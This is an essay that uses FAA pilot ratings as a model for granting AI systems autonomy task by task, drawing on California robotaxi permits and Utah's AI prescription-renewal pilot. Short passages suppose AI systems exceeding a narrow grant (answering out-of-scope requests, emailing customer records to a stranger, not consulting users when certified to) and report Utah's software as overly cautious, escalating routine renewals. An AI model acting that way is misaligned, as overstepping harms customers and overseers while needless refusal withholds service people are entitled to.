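# Pilot Type Ratings as a Model for Granting AI Autonomy Task by Task

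## Pilot ratings and the question they raise for AI

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, issues a pilot a basic certificate and over the years adds permissions to fly other kinds of aircraft, to fly in cloud, or to fly for pay. A pilot who is allowed to take friends up in a small propeller aeroplane in clear weather needs more training and another test to fly the same aeroplane through cloud or to take a job flying it. Most other countries license pilots in a similar way.

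Companies now deploy AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, without a person approving each step. Someone has to decide which tasks to hand over, on what evidence, and when to take them back. Aviation regulators have made the same decisions about pilots for about a century, and they make them separately for each kind of flying.

### How a pilot's permissions build up

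A certificate is the basic licence. The list in the eCFR's *§ 61.5 Certificates and ratings issued under this part* runs from student through sport, recreational, private and commercial to airline transport pilot. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, or CFR.)

A rating is an entry on the pilot's certificate. The eCFR's *§ 1.1 General definitions* describes it as setting out "special conditions, privileges, or limitations", so a rating can narrow what a pilot may do as well as widen it. Most ratings specify the aircraft by category, class or type. Category is the broadest and separates airplanes from rotorcraft, gliders, balloons and other aircraft. Class divides a category by how the aircraft operate, so airplanes are split into single-engine and multiengine, land and sea. A type rating covers one make and basic model, and pilots need one only for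 certain aircraft, chiefly large ones and jets. The instrument rating concerns how a pilot flies, and allows its holder to fly by instruments in weather too poor for visual flight.

An endorsement is a lesser authorization than a rating. An instructor trains the pilot in a particular feature or operation and signs the pilot's logbook to attest proficiency, and no government examiner takes part. The eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires an endorsement to command, for example, an airplane with a tailwheel or an engine of more than 200 horsepower. Student pilots have no ratings. They fly solo entirely on endorsements, which instructors usually limit to a specific make and model, as Parson (2006) explains in *Pilot Certificates, Ratings, and Endorsements*.

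A student who wants to become an airline captain first needs her instructor's endorsement to fly one model of trainer alone. The eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* requires at least 40 hours of flight time for a private certificate, including 20 hours of instruction and 10 hours solo. Once her instructor signs that she is ready and she passes a practical test with an examiner, the FAA issues a private certificate with a rating for single-engine land airplanes. She may then carry passengers but, with narrow exceptions, may not charge for it. She can earn an instrument rating with more instruction and another practical test. To move up to a more powerful single-engine airplane, she needs only her instructor's signature.

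The commercial certificate lets a pilot fly for pay. It requires 250 flight hours under § 61.129 of the CFR (2014) and a further practical test. Adding the multiengine class requires another test. The next certificate, airline transport pilot, ordinarily requires 1,500 hours under § 61.159, including 500 hours of cross-country flying and 100 at night. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) added an FAA-approved training programme and at least 50 hours in multiengine airplanes.

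Once an airline hires a pilot, it takes over part of the work of vouching for her. A pilot who seeks a type rating independently at this level needs training and an endorsement from an instructor, and must pass a practical test. The eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* lets an airline's employee instead present a record of completing the airline's own approved programme for that type, and use a proficiency check to satisfy the flying requirement. An FAA inspector or certain FAA-authorised evaluators may conduct the check.

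She starts as second in command. FAA-approved check pilots must find her competent in that particular aircraft before releasing her from training, and they ensure she stays competent in service. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes both duties. To become captain, she needs, under § 121.436, the airline transport certificate, the type rating for the aircraft she will fly, and 1,000 hours of qualifying experience, typically as an airline second in command. Another FAA rule requires an inspector to watch her fly at least one leg as a new captain. The jet therefore requires an approved training programme, an authorised evaluator, the airline's check pilots and a government inspector, whereas the tailwheel aircraft required only one instructor's signature.

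### Approving the pilot, the aircraft and the airline

The FAA approves the aeroplane separately from these steps, by issuing a type certificate for its design, which is easy to confuse with a pilot's type rating. The eCFR gives "type" two legal meanings. On a pilot's certificate, it means a specific make and basic model, such as the DC-7, including any modifications that don't change its handling. In design approval, it means a group of aircraft similar in design, such as the DC-7 and DC-7C together. Parson, in *A Touch of Class (and Category)*, describes the distinction as "performance (planes) and privileges (people)".

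The airline needs its own approval. The FAA issues each airline operations specifications, which limit how it may use its aircraft and crews. The eCFR rules on dispatching flights refer to these specifications for the airports the airline uses, the weather it requires at alternate airports, and the equipment that may be out of order at takeoff. Even a qualified captain in a certified jet may not take off from an airport that isn't on the airline's list unless the airport, the weather and the dispatch all meet set conditions.

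Software that makes flying decisions fits this division badly. It is a product that a company designs and sells, so a regulator can examine its design, but it also does what the licensed person used to do. The same is true outside aviation. An AI system that settles insurance claims is a vendor's product that does a claims adjuster's job. Should a regulator certify such a system like an aircraft or examine it like a pilot?

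*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, from a committee of the standards body ASTM International, distinguishes two ways to achieve safety in aviation. Design assurance relies on how engineers design and build a system, while operational safety assurance relies on procedures and on training the people who carry them out. The committee argues that as automation takes over operational decisions, parts of operational safety assurance will have to blend with design assurance. It doubts that existing engineering methods will be enough for this, since operational safety depends so much on experience and on adapting to traffic and weather.

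Licensing suits automated systems less well. An airline transport pilot may have to show a minimum visual acuity within the six months before a flight, and the committee asks what such a rule could mean for a system that does not rely on human sight. It concludes that traditional training, qualification and licensing are "no longer appropriate" where automation takes over functions that a certified person or organisation used to perform. The white paper raises many more questions than it settles, and its contributors include people from Wing and Wisk, companies that develop autonomous aircraft and would gain from new rules, but the eyesight example is still hard to rebut.

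ASTM is firmer on accountability, holding that only a human or an organisation of humans can answer for what automation does. Its white paper would hold the operator accountable, much as an airline remains accountable for maintenance it contracts out. That does not settle who would have the captain's emergency authority. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from the rules but must be able to explain the decision afterwards. Current regulations give that power to the pilot personally, not to the airline. The committee leaves open whether software could ever have it.

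*Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026) describes a simulator experiment with a powered-lift aircraft, which takes off vertically and cruises on wings. The FAA sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy. Three licensed pilots with no powered-lift experience flew the aircraft by remote control, using conventional cockpit displays and computer-assisted controls. Three people who had only ever flown as airline passengers used a more automated system, in which the user steers the flight path directly and the computer handles failures. Both groups flew the same route with failures along the way, and the non-pilots flew it more safely and precisely. All three licensed pilots also got the aircraft's weight and balance wrong when calculating it by hand, a task that Martos and Duerksen think the licensing test should drop.

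The study cannot show that pilot licences are worthless, because it tested only six people in a simulator and the two groups differed in equipment as well as training. It does illustrate how much skill can shift from the pilot to the machine, where a test of the pilot no longer measures it. Martos and Duerksen therefore want the FAA to develop pilot rules and aircraft rules together, since a change in one affects the other.

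Martos and Duerksen also think the FAA sorts pilots' ratings by the wrong feature. The ratings are based on how an aircraft stays up, on wings or on rotors, because with mechanical controls, the skills a pilot needed depended on the method of lift. Computerised controls remove that dependence, so the two would add a licence category defined by the pilot's interface. They think requiring a type rating on top of the old categories would defeat the purpose, because the pilot would first have to learn the skills that the automation replaces. They report that the easy-to-fly control system in their experiment, which NASA developed, has not reached production, partly because no licence exists for flying it. Licensing AI systems by human profession could likewise sort them by the wrong feature.

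### Autonomy, capability and grants

Applying the comparison to AI requires distinguishing a general-purpose model from a deployed system. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a current chatbot, can attempt tasks in many domains but was not built for any one of them. A deployed system is such a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, as used in one setting. If the same model drafts letters in a law office and, with other tools, updates records in a hospital, it is part of two deployed systems.

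Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone permits it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, gives the example of a system that can run a warehouse on its own. Its capability is the same in a care home, but that does not authorise it to work as independently there.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human approval, but accounts differ on how it relates to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a 2023 scheme from Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as capabilities progress. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something the developer chooses and sorts it into five levels by the role left to the user. In its examples, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool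 is a calculator can have a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Licensing needs this second usage, because a regulator could not grant or withhold autonomy that simply rose with capability.

A grant, such as a pilot's certificate with its ratings, permits a named holder to do a defined set of tasks under stated conditions without approval of each action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes something similar for software. It separates which actions a system may take part in from how independently it may take them. At the fourth of the framework's five levels, the system carries out consequential actions alone "within a bounded authority envelope".

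An AI grant most naturally belongs to the deployed system, because a new tool or instruction can change what the same model does. Feng and colleagues likewise define an agent as a combination of software that includes one or more models. Holding a grant does not make the software answerable for anything, and if ASTM's committee is right, some person or organisation still has to be answerable.

### Whether to grant autonomy task by task

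Should developers and regulators grant AI systems autonomy task by task, as the FAA grants pilots their ratings, and what would have to be true of AI for that to work? The alternatives are unattractive. A person can approve every action, which gives up much of the benefit of automation, or someone can judge the system once and then trust it with any task.

Researchers have begun to propose granting AI autonomy task by task. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent starts by only observing and cannot promote itself. Once it has begun to work on a skill, each further promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. If quality falls, the system immediately withdraws autonomy for that skill without waiting for a person.

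*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) borrows more directly from human licensing. The researchers assessed AI agents against the basic curriculum for trainee controllers at NATS, Britain's main air traffic service. Only part of the curriculum fitted, so they kept the objectives on safety, controlling, planning and coordination and left out communication and human factors for now.

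Pilot type ratings rest on two assumptions about human skill that may not hold for AI. The FAA tests a captain on each jet type she commands because skill in one does not guarantee skill in another. Within a type, an examiner watches a few manoeuvres and infers that she can manage the rest. Neither assumption is obviously true of a general-purpose model. The same training produces its skill at law, medicine and programming, so a result in one might be informative about the others. Its performance might also differ sharply between two tasks that look alike to a person, and then even a narrow test would be an unreliable guide to the tasks it left out.

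The other assumption is that the holder stays within the grant. Pilots' abilities roughly match their permissions. An airline captain with no helicopter training mostly cannot fly a helicopter, knows she can't, and would risk her career and her life by trying. A general-purpose model can do far more than any narrow grant allows. A system permitted to answer billing questions can usually also write code and discuss medical symptoms, and it may well do so if a customer asks and nothing prevents it. It has no career to lose, so its limits have to come from its training or from the tools and permissions the deployer gives it. A test of how well it answers billing questions does not show whether those limits hold.

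## What a single grant covers

Someone has to define the limits of a system's grant before anyone can check whether the system stays within them. For pilots, the FAA sets most of these limits in § 61.31, the rule on type ratings and endorsements. A pilot needs a separate rating for each type of airliner, but usually not for each type of light aeroplane. The reason for this difference bears directly on how finely to divide an AI system's permissions.

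### Where the FAA draws the lines

The eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires a type rating for large aircraft (except balloons and airships), turbojet airplanes, powered-lift, and any other aircraft the FAA names when it certifies a design. "Large" means a maximum takeoff weight above 12,500 pounds.

For lighter aircraft, the FAA requires endorsements for certain features that might catch out a pilot who is used to something else. Training for a tailwheel airplane must include crosswind landings and go-arounds, because these airplanes tend to swing round on the ground. For pressurized aircraft that can fly above 25,000 feet, the pilot learns to recognise oxygen starvation and practises an emergency descent. Pilots also need an endorsement to use night-vision goggles, even though the goggles are not part of the aircraft's design. Glider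 pilots need one for each method of launch, even if they fly the same glider. One endorsement generally covers every aircraft with the feature, so a pilot endorsed in one light tailwheel airplane may legally fly others in the same class.

The list of endorsements has grown. Anyone who commanded a tailwheel airplane before 15 April 1991 is exempt from the tailwheel endorsement, and the FAA added the newest endorsement in July 2025. It covers aircraft with simplified flight controls, in which the pilot directs the flight path and a computer works the control surfaces and the engine. The eCFR text requires training and an endorsement on each model, even though such aircraft should be easier to fly. This is probably because two manufacturers' computers can behave quite differently, and nobody yet knows how much of what a pilot learns on one will help with another.

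The same rule also sets requirements according to who could get hurt. A pilot with the right training and an instructor's endorsement may fly a light aircraft alone without the rating for its category or class, but she needs the rating to carry another person or fly for pay.

The instrument rating covers a kind of operation, so a pilot who holds it for airplanes can use it in any light airplane she is otherwise qualified to command. The FAA can also print a limitation on a certificate. Under § 61.133, a commercial airplane pilot with no instrument rating has a certificate that bars her from carrying passengers for hire at night or on cross-country flights of more than 50 nautical miles, though she can still tow banners for pay at night.

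### How finely to divide

A private pilot who trained and tested in a Cessna 172 may rent a Piper Warrior the next day and take her family flying, even if she has never sat in one. Both are single-engine land airplanes of modest power, and one class rating covers them and hundreds of other models. The FAA does not require her to fly with an instructor first, though flying clubs and insurers usually want her to.

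The two airplanes do differ in ways that matter. The Cessna can draw fuel from both wings at once, but the Warrior's pilot has to switch tanks, and a pilot who forgets can stop the engine with plenty of fuel still aboard. The FAA evidently accepts some risk of this sort in small, slow aircraft with a few people on board, but not in a jet with 150 passengers. It therefore lets skill carry over by default where the risk looks low and requires new proof of skill where the risk looks high.

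This practice implies that an extra boundary between grants is worth having if the chance that a competent holder will fail on the other side, multiplied by the harm that failure would do, exceeds the cost of training and testing everyone who crosses. The FAA does not publish this calculation, and an aircraft's weight is only a rough measure of the harm. But the rule does explain why endorsements exist. A signature costs much less than a checkride, so a boundary that requires only a signature can be worth having even where a full test would cost too much.

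The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) warns that wide variation among aircraft makes pilots more expensive to qualify. It also warns of "negative transfer", where habits from one aircraft cause mistakes in another, and asks manufacturers and operators to agree on a common core of what pilots must know. Dividing AI permissions finely will similarly add work that is easy to underrate, since each extra category needs its own evidence.

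A grant of autonomy to an AI system can be limited by task, by the conditions of use, by how serious an error would be, or by how independently the system acts. Regulators and researchers have tried or proposed all of these limits.

### By task

The FAA bases its framework on the idea that designers automate specific tasks rather than the aircraft itself. It considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements or choosing a method of approval. Even "navigating the aircraft" may be too broad, and the designer may have to break it into smaller tasks to specify what the automation and the pilot must each be able to do. The framework sets out principles to guide later rules, so manufacturers cannot yet win approval simply by meeting it.

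Each automated task falls into one of four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot but cannot do the task. Supervised automation can do it while the pilot watches, ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, but the pilot does the task in any conditions it cannot handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the system has to handle every condition it could meet. Most AI systems that people call autonomous would fit better under "alternative", because they can hand a difficult case to a human.

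A company's grant for a customer-service system might allow it to explain charges unaided and draft refunds for an employee to check, but not to change who owns an account. Utah has done something similar in medicine by listing the drugs whose prescriptions an AI system may renew.

A list of approved tasks can miss risks that arise when the system combines them. The FAA notes that automated tasks can together become complex enough to pose a significant risk, since the pilot has to predict how they will behave in time to step in. The problem can be simpler with an AI agent. If it has permission to read customer records and to send email, it can email the records to a stranger, even though each task is reasonable on its own.

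### By conditions

The most developed grants of this kind are for self-driving cars. A manufacturer defines an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then issues a permit for that domain.

The current terms, which the state adopted in April 2026, are in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. It must also list the conditions that they cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, and explain what a vehicle will do on meeting one. Seven kinds of change require an amended permit before they take effect:

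- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in maximum speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a listed restriction
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For an ordinary car, an amendment requires at least 25,000 more miles of testing and an updated safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. A pilot's class rating has no comparable requirement, so she can take her Cessna to a new state without telling anyone.

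The DMV can narrow a permit as well as widen it. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo could operate its robotaxis in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose until the department enlarged its territory on 21 November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It did so because three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident, and it planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports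 that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only to California.

The DMV barred the cars from freeways because, Paoletto reports, they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and narrower restrictions. A ban on construction zones alone would have relied on the cars to recognise them, which they had failed to do. But a car can determine from its map whether it is on a freeway. Conditions make a good boundary only if the system, or something monitoring it, can detect when it has crossed.

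The same holds for software. Any computer can check a condition like "only on weekdays between nine and five", but "only when the customer is not distressed" depends on a judgement that the system may get wrong, perhaps especially in the cases that matter.

### By consequence of error

Heavy trucks and cars share freeways and follow largely the same rules, but trucks do far more damage when they hit something, so California requires more testing for them. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules, a manufacturer needs at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can deploy a driverless car or light van commercially, and at least a million miles for a vehicle over 10,000 pounds.

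The California DMV rules also give heavy trucks a narrower domain. They may run only on specified routes, and they must avoid local streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless the street lies directly between depots, warehouses or similar sites. Testing has just begun. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

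The simplest equivalent for an office system is a dollar limit. A company might let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 on its own and send anything larger to an employee, although a $5,000 refund takes no more skill. But software errors add up in a way that one pilot's do not. If an agent misreads the refund policy, it may do so for every customer who asks, and 100,000 wrong refunds of $50 come to $5 million. The grant therefore needs to limit the total as well as each action. Many consequences also have no price set in advance. For example, a file that an agent deletes may be a duplicate or the only copy.

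### By degree of autonomy

In the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues, the user is in turn an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research and gets suggestions for search terms. A collaborator shares a plan with the agent, divides up the work, and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives direction when the agent asks but can no longer edit its work directly. An approver is needed only when the agent gets stuck, for instance because it lacks a password, or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

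"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which one agent may operate in one environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it will operate at that level and no higher, and the certifier would also run private tests. Because the certificate covers a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and setting, a change to any of them could invalidate it, though renewal could be quick after a minor update. This is stricter than California's autonomous vehicle permit in one respect, since new driving software is not by itself among the seven changes that require an amendment to the permit.

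The test that Feng and colleagues propose does not match what the certificate is meant to guarantee. They suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a pass mark. This measures how little help the agent needs, which is close to measuring its capability. It does not show that an agent certified to consult its user will keep doing so when it could manage alone. They also argue that autonomy is separate from capability, which seems to call for a different test.

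Adjacent levels of autonomy can also differ less in risk than they seem to, because requiring approval protects people only if the approver reads what she is approving. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

A certificate of this kind doesn't specify which tasks the agent may do, and a single maximum level of autonomy works badly for a job whose tasks need different levels. An agent that handles invoices might safely read them unsupervised but should ask before paying one. *The Digital Apprentice*, which sets a separate level for each skill, handles this better, as do the FAA's categories. A workable grant probably has to combine all four kinds of limit. For example, it might let a system issue refunds without approval for orders placed in the past 30 days, up to $50 each and $2,000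 a day.

### Why AI tasks are harder to list than aircraft

The FAA has an advantage in that manufacturers have already divided aircraft into types. An Airbus A320 comes with a type certificate and a data plate, so pilots know which type they are flying. Tasks don't come with set boundaries. Someone has to choose a category such as "answering billing questions", and another person could reasonably have defined the task differently.

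Task descriptions also overlap. Suppose a customer asks whether to pay off a balance now or spread it over a year. The reply answers a billing question, but it may also be financial advice. A system permitted to do only one of these has to decide which it is doing, and so does anyone who audits it later. Aircraft rarely pose this problem, because the FAA assigns each design to a category and a class.

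Some tasks also contain other tasks. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how their organisations decide what to trust AI with. One had worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies. His customers wanted an operator to press a button, give the vehicle a mission and wait for it to come back. He estimated that engineers had to break that single task into about 250 parts and take each one seriously. This is harder with an AI agent, because it often chooses its steps after starting work, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

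The same engineer described what can happen when people extend a task without noticing that it has become a different task. His colleagues gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and set off its own emergency shutdown. The added autonomy had in effect made the vehicle a new type, although it looked the same and had the same name.

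Firms already divide authority between people and AI without a tidy list of tasks. Bosch and colleagues found that AI's authority varied by task and by layer within a single organisation. At a company that modernises old software, agents worked independently to reconstruct how legacy systems functioned, while people made the important architectural decisions. An automotive team gave AI little authority over the design of the whole system, moderate authority over components, and growing authority over reworking individual modules. Both firms gave AI more freedom where a mistake would stay local, which is roughly where the aviation rule would put the boundary.

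The researchers turned this into a five-level scale of authority. It runs from assistance with local tasks, through work within a set workflow, a component or a whole system, to action across several organisations. None of the 18 interviewees said their organisation had reached the top level. Bosch and colleagues suggest that an organisation takes on too much risk if it gives AI more authority than its testing, data controls, technical containment and human oversight can support, and creates needless friction if it builds those protections but grants little authority. They offer this as a hypothesis. Their interviewees were few, chosen for variety, and mostly talking about software development at their own firms.

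One interviewee's bank avoided having to list tasks by requiring human review for every AI system it used. He acknowledged that this slowed the bank down but defended it as a deliberate trade for lower risk. The policy is like requiring a type rating for every light aeroplane, which would be safe and simple to administer but would probably stop many competent pilots from flying.

The opposite course, one broad class rating for office work, would require a record of which differences between tasks matter, and AI does not yet have one. The FAA can group light aeroplanes because decades of accidents have shown which differences matter, such as that a tailwheel matters more than wing position. It has no such record for simplified flight controls, so it certifies pilots of those aircraft model by model. AI systems are closer to that case. A cautious regulator would start with narrow grants for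 high-stakes tasks and merge them as evidence showed that competence at one extended to the next.

A grant can be less vague if it names actions instead of tasks. A company can list every operation its payment software accepts, and set a limit on each, much more easily than it can list the jobs that might involve a payment. This works less well for tools with many uses. An AI can use the same email account to send an appointment reminder or legal advice, so a grant that covers email still has to describe what the messages may contain, and someone has to decide borderline cases.

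## AI systems with narrow licences, and proposals for more

Utah chose a task that was easier to define because it came with a list of drugs. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to renew certain prescriptions by chatting with software from Doctronic, a company founded in 2023. The patient picks a drug from the approved list, answers health questions and pays $4. Doctors check the software's early decisions and, under the plan, will eventually check only a sample. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, describes the programme as the first in the country to authorize AI to renew prescriptions autonomously.

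### What Utah allowed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the final contract despite its title. Doctronic, the office and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, signed it in October 2025. It ran for 12 months from signing, and more than two of those months had passed before Doctronic opened to patients.

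The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it to a Utah resident. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The drug must also be on a list of 192 drugs, which includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

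Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The software matches the name and reads the dose, then checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose, it must pass her case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, whether her health has changed and whether she has had the right laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy labelled as AI-generated.

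The patient may ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist may refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor. The software must also escalate any case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug.

That last safeguard depends heavily on what the patient reports. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with periodic blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Waymo's cars had a similar weakness with construction zones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) shows that state officials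 considered whether to require access to patients' health records. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state medical board, lists better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

The Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take action against Doctronic for the unlicensed practice of medicine, provided the company stayed within the contract, but this promise is not legally a licence. The state can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. A pilot is much better protected, because she can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board if the FAA revokes her certificate.

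### How the doctors' checks taper off

Under the contract, a doctor checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends each renewal itself and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

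Accounts differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies to all drugs together or to each class. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it applied to each category. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, described it as the first 250 patients. The commentary matches the signed contract, which sets a single count and doesn't mention classes. But the state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within it and the office has approved the move.

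The change makes the pilot programme more like aviation's class ratings, with the same problem of deciding what belongs together. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes. One of them, "inflammation and pain", contains ibuprofen, asthma inhalers, hay fever tablets and hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina and requires regular eye examinations. If the state uses these classes as its groups, the software could leave the first phase for all of these drugs after 250 renewals of hay fever tablets. Even a well-chosen sample of 250 could easily miss a rare, serious error.

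Doctronic may also need a long time to satisfy the new rule, which would require 2,250 checked prescriptions across nine classes. Its software completed fewer than 600 renewals in its first nine months. At that pace, clearing every class would take almost three years, even if patients' requests were spread evenly across the classes. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class for blood thinners and similar medicines, so that class would probably accumulate checked prescriptions slowly.

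The contract also sets no score that the software must reach before moving on, though it requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software, how many requests the software approves and whether the prescriptions reach the pharmacy. At least in their first agreement, Utah's officials kept more discretion than an FAA examiner, who works from published standards that include how many feet a pilot may stray from her altitude.

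### What the results show so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had been told of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had classified the disagreements between its software and its doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it noted that outside security testers had found weaknesses under deliberate attack.

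In May 2026, the state released figures for the pilot's first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about six or seven of every 100 cases, the software recommended a renewal the doctor did not endorse.

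The 91% score should be judged against how often two doctors would agree. State officials told the medical board that clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. If that is right, much of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences in judgement. But a minor disagreement over timing counts the same in an agreement rate as a missed drug interaction, so the severity of the disagreements matters more than their number. Doctronic supplied the assessments of severity too.

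On 22 October 2026, the Utah radio station KUER published a report with the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, which had obtained data that Doctronic sent to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the report, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI in each case. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state was only then checking the company's figures, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

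The low completion rate seems to conflict with the 72% from May, probably because the two figures have different denominators. If a patient gives up, fails the identity check or asks for a drug that isn't on the list, that may count as a request even though it produces no recommendation. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told the Associated Press that the software had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This caution protects patients but saves doctors little time, and saving their time was one of the reasons for the pilot.

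The 13 flagged cases are harder to interpret. If reviewers looked at every completed renewal, they flagged slightly more than 2%. Doctronic's founders had expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and at that rate 20,000 renewals would produce more than 400 flagged cases. Some would be harmless, and the rate can't be estimated precisely from 13 cases. Still, it seems too high to justify checking only one renewal in ten or twenty.

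The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. Its first term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend the pilot. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests that the state extended it. Some groups of drugs may have moved to a later phase since the summer.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board had no part in approving the pilot. Its chair, family physician Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). Perrone also found that the five-member board of AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctor.

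On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. (Perrone dates the letter to March, but the state's reply gives the April date.) The doctors objected to software renewing prescriptions without clinical oversight. Smith argued that a renewal involves a fresh decision. He often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed, so a drug that was right when first prescribed may now be wrong. The American Medical Association has made much the same point.

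The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. They saw no reason for a suspension, because a doctor was still checking every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and suggested that it should have acted in a public meeting.

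The state's answer was sound for the phase the pilot was in, but the board was worried about later phases, and the pilot is designed to phase out the safeguard that officials cited in its defence. The officials promised that the software would have to show consistent safety first, but without a published pass mark, the board could not know how much safety would be enough.

The doctors have since gained some influence. The board set up an AI working group that now sees clinical proposals before approval, and the AI office will also send new proposals to outside evaluators. The state took two drugs off Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital. Similarly, an FAA official who doubted a pilot's skill in one aircraft could remove that rating and leave the rest.

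### The agreements that followed

Utah has since authorized several other companies. Legion Health and August AI may renew existing prescriptions. The drugs Legion may renew are maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Expect Fitness may assess patients and assign physical therapy exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) mentions postpartum physical therapy among the new uses.

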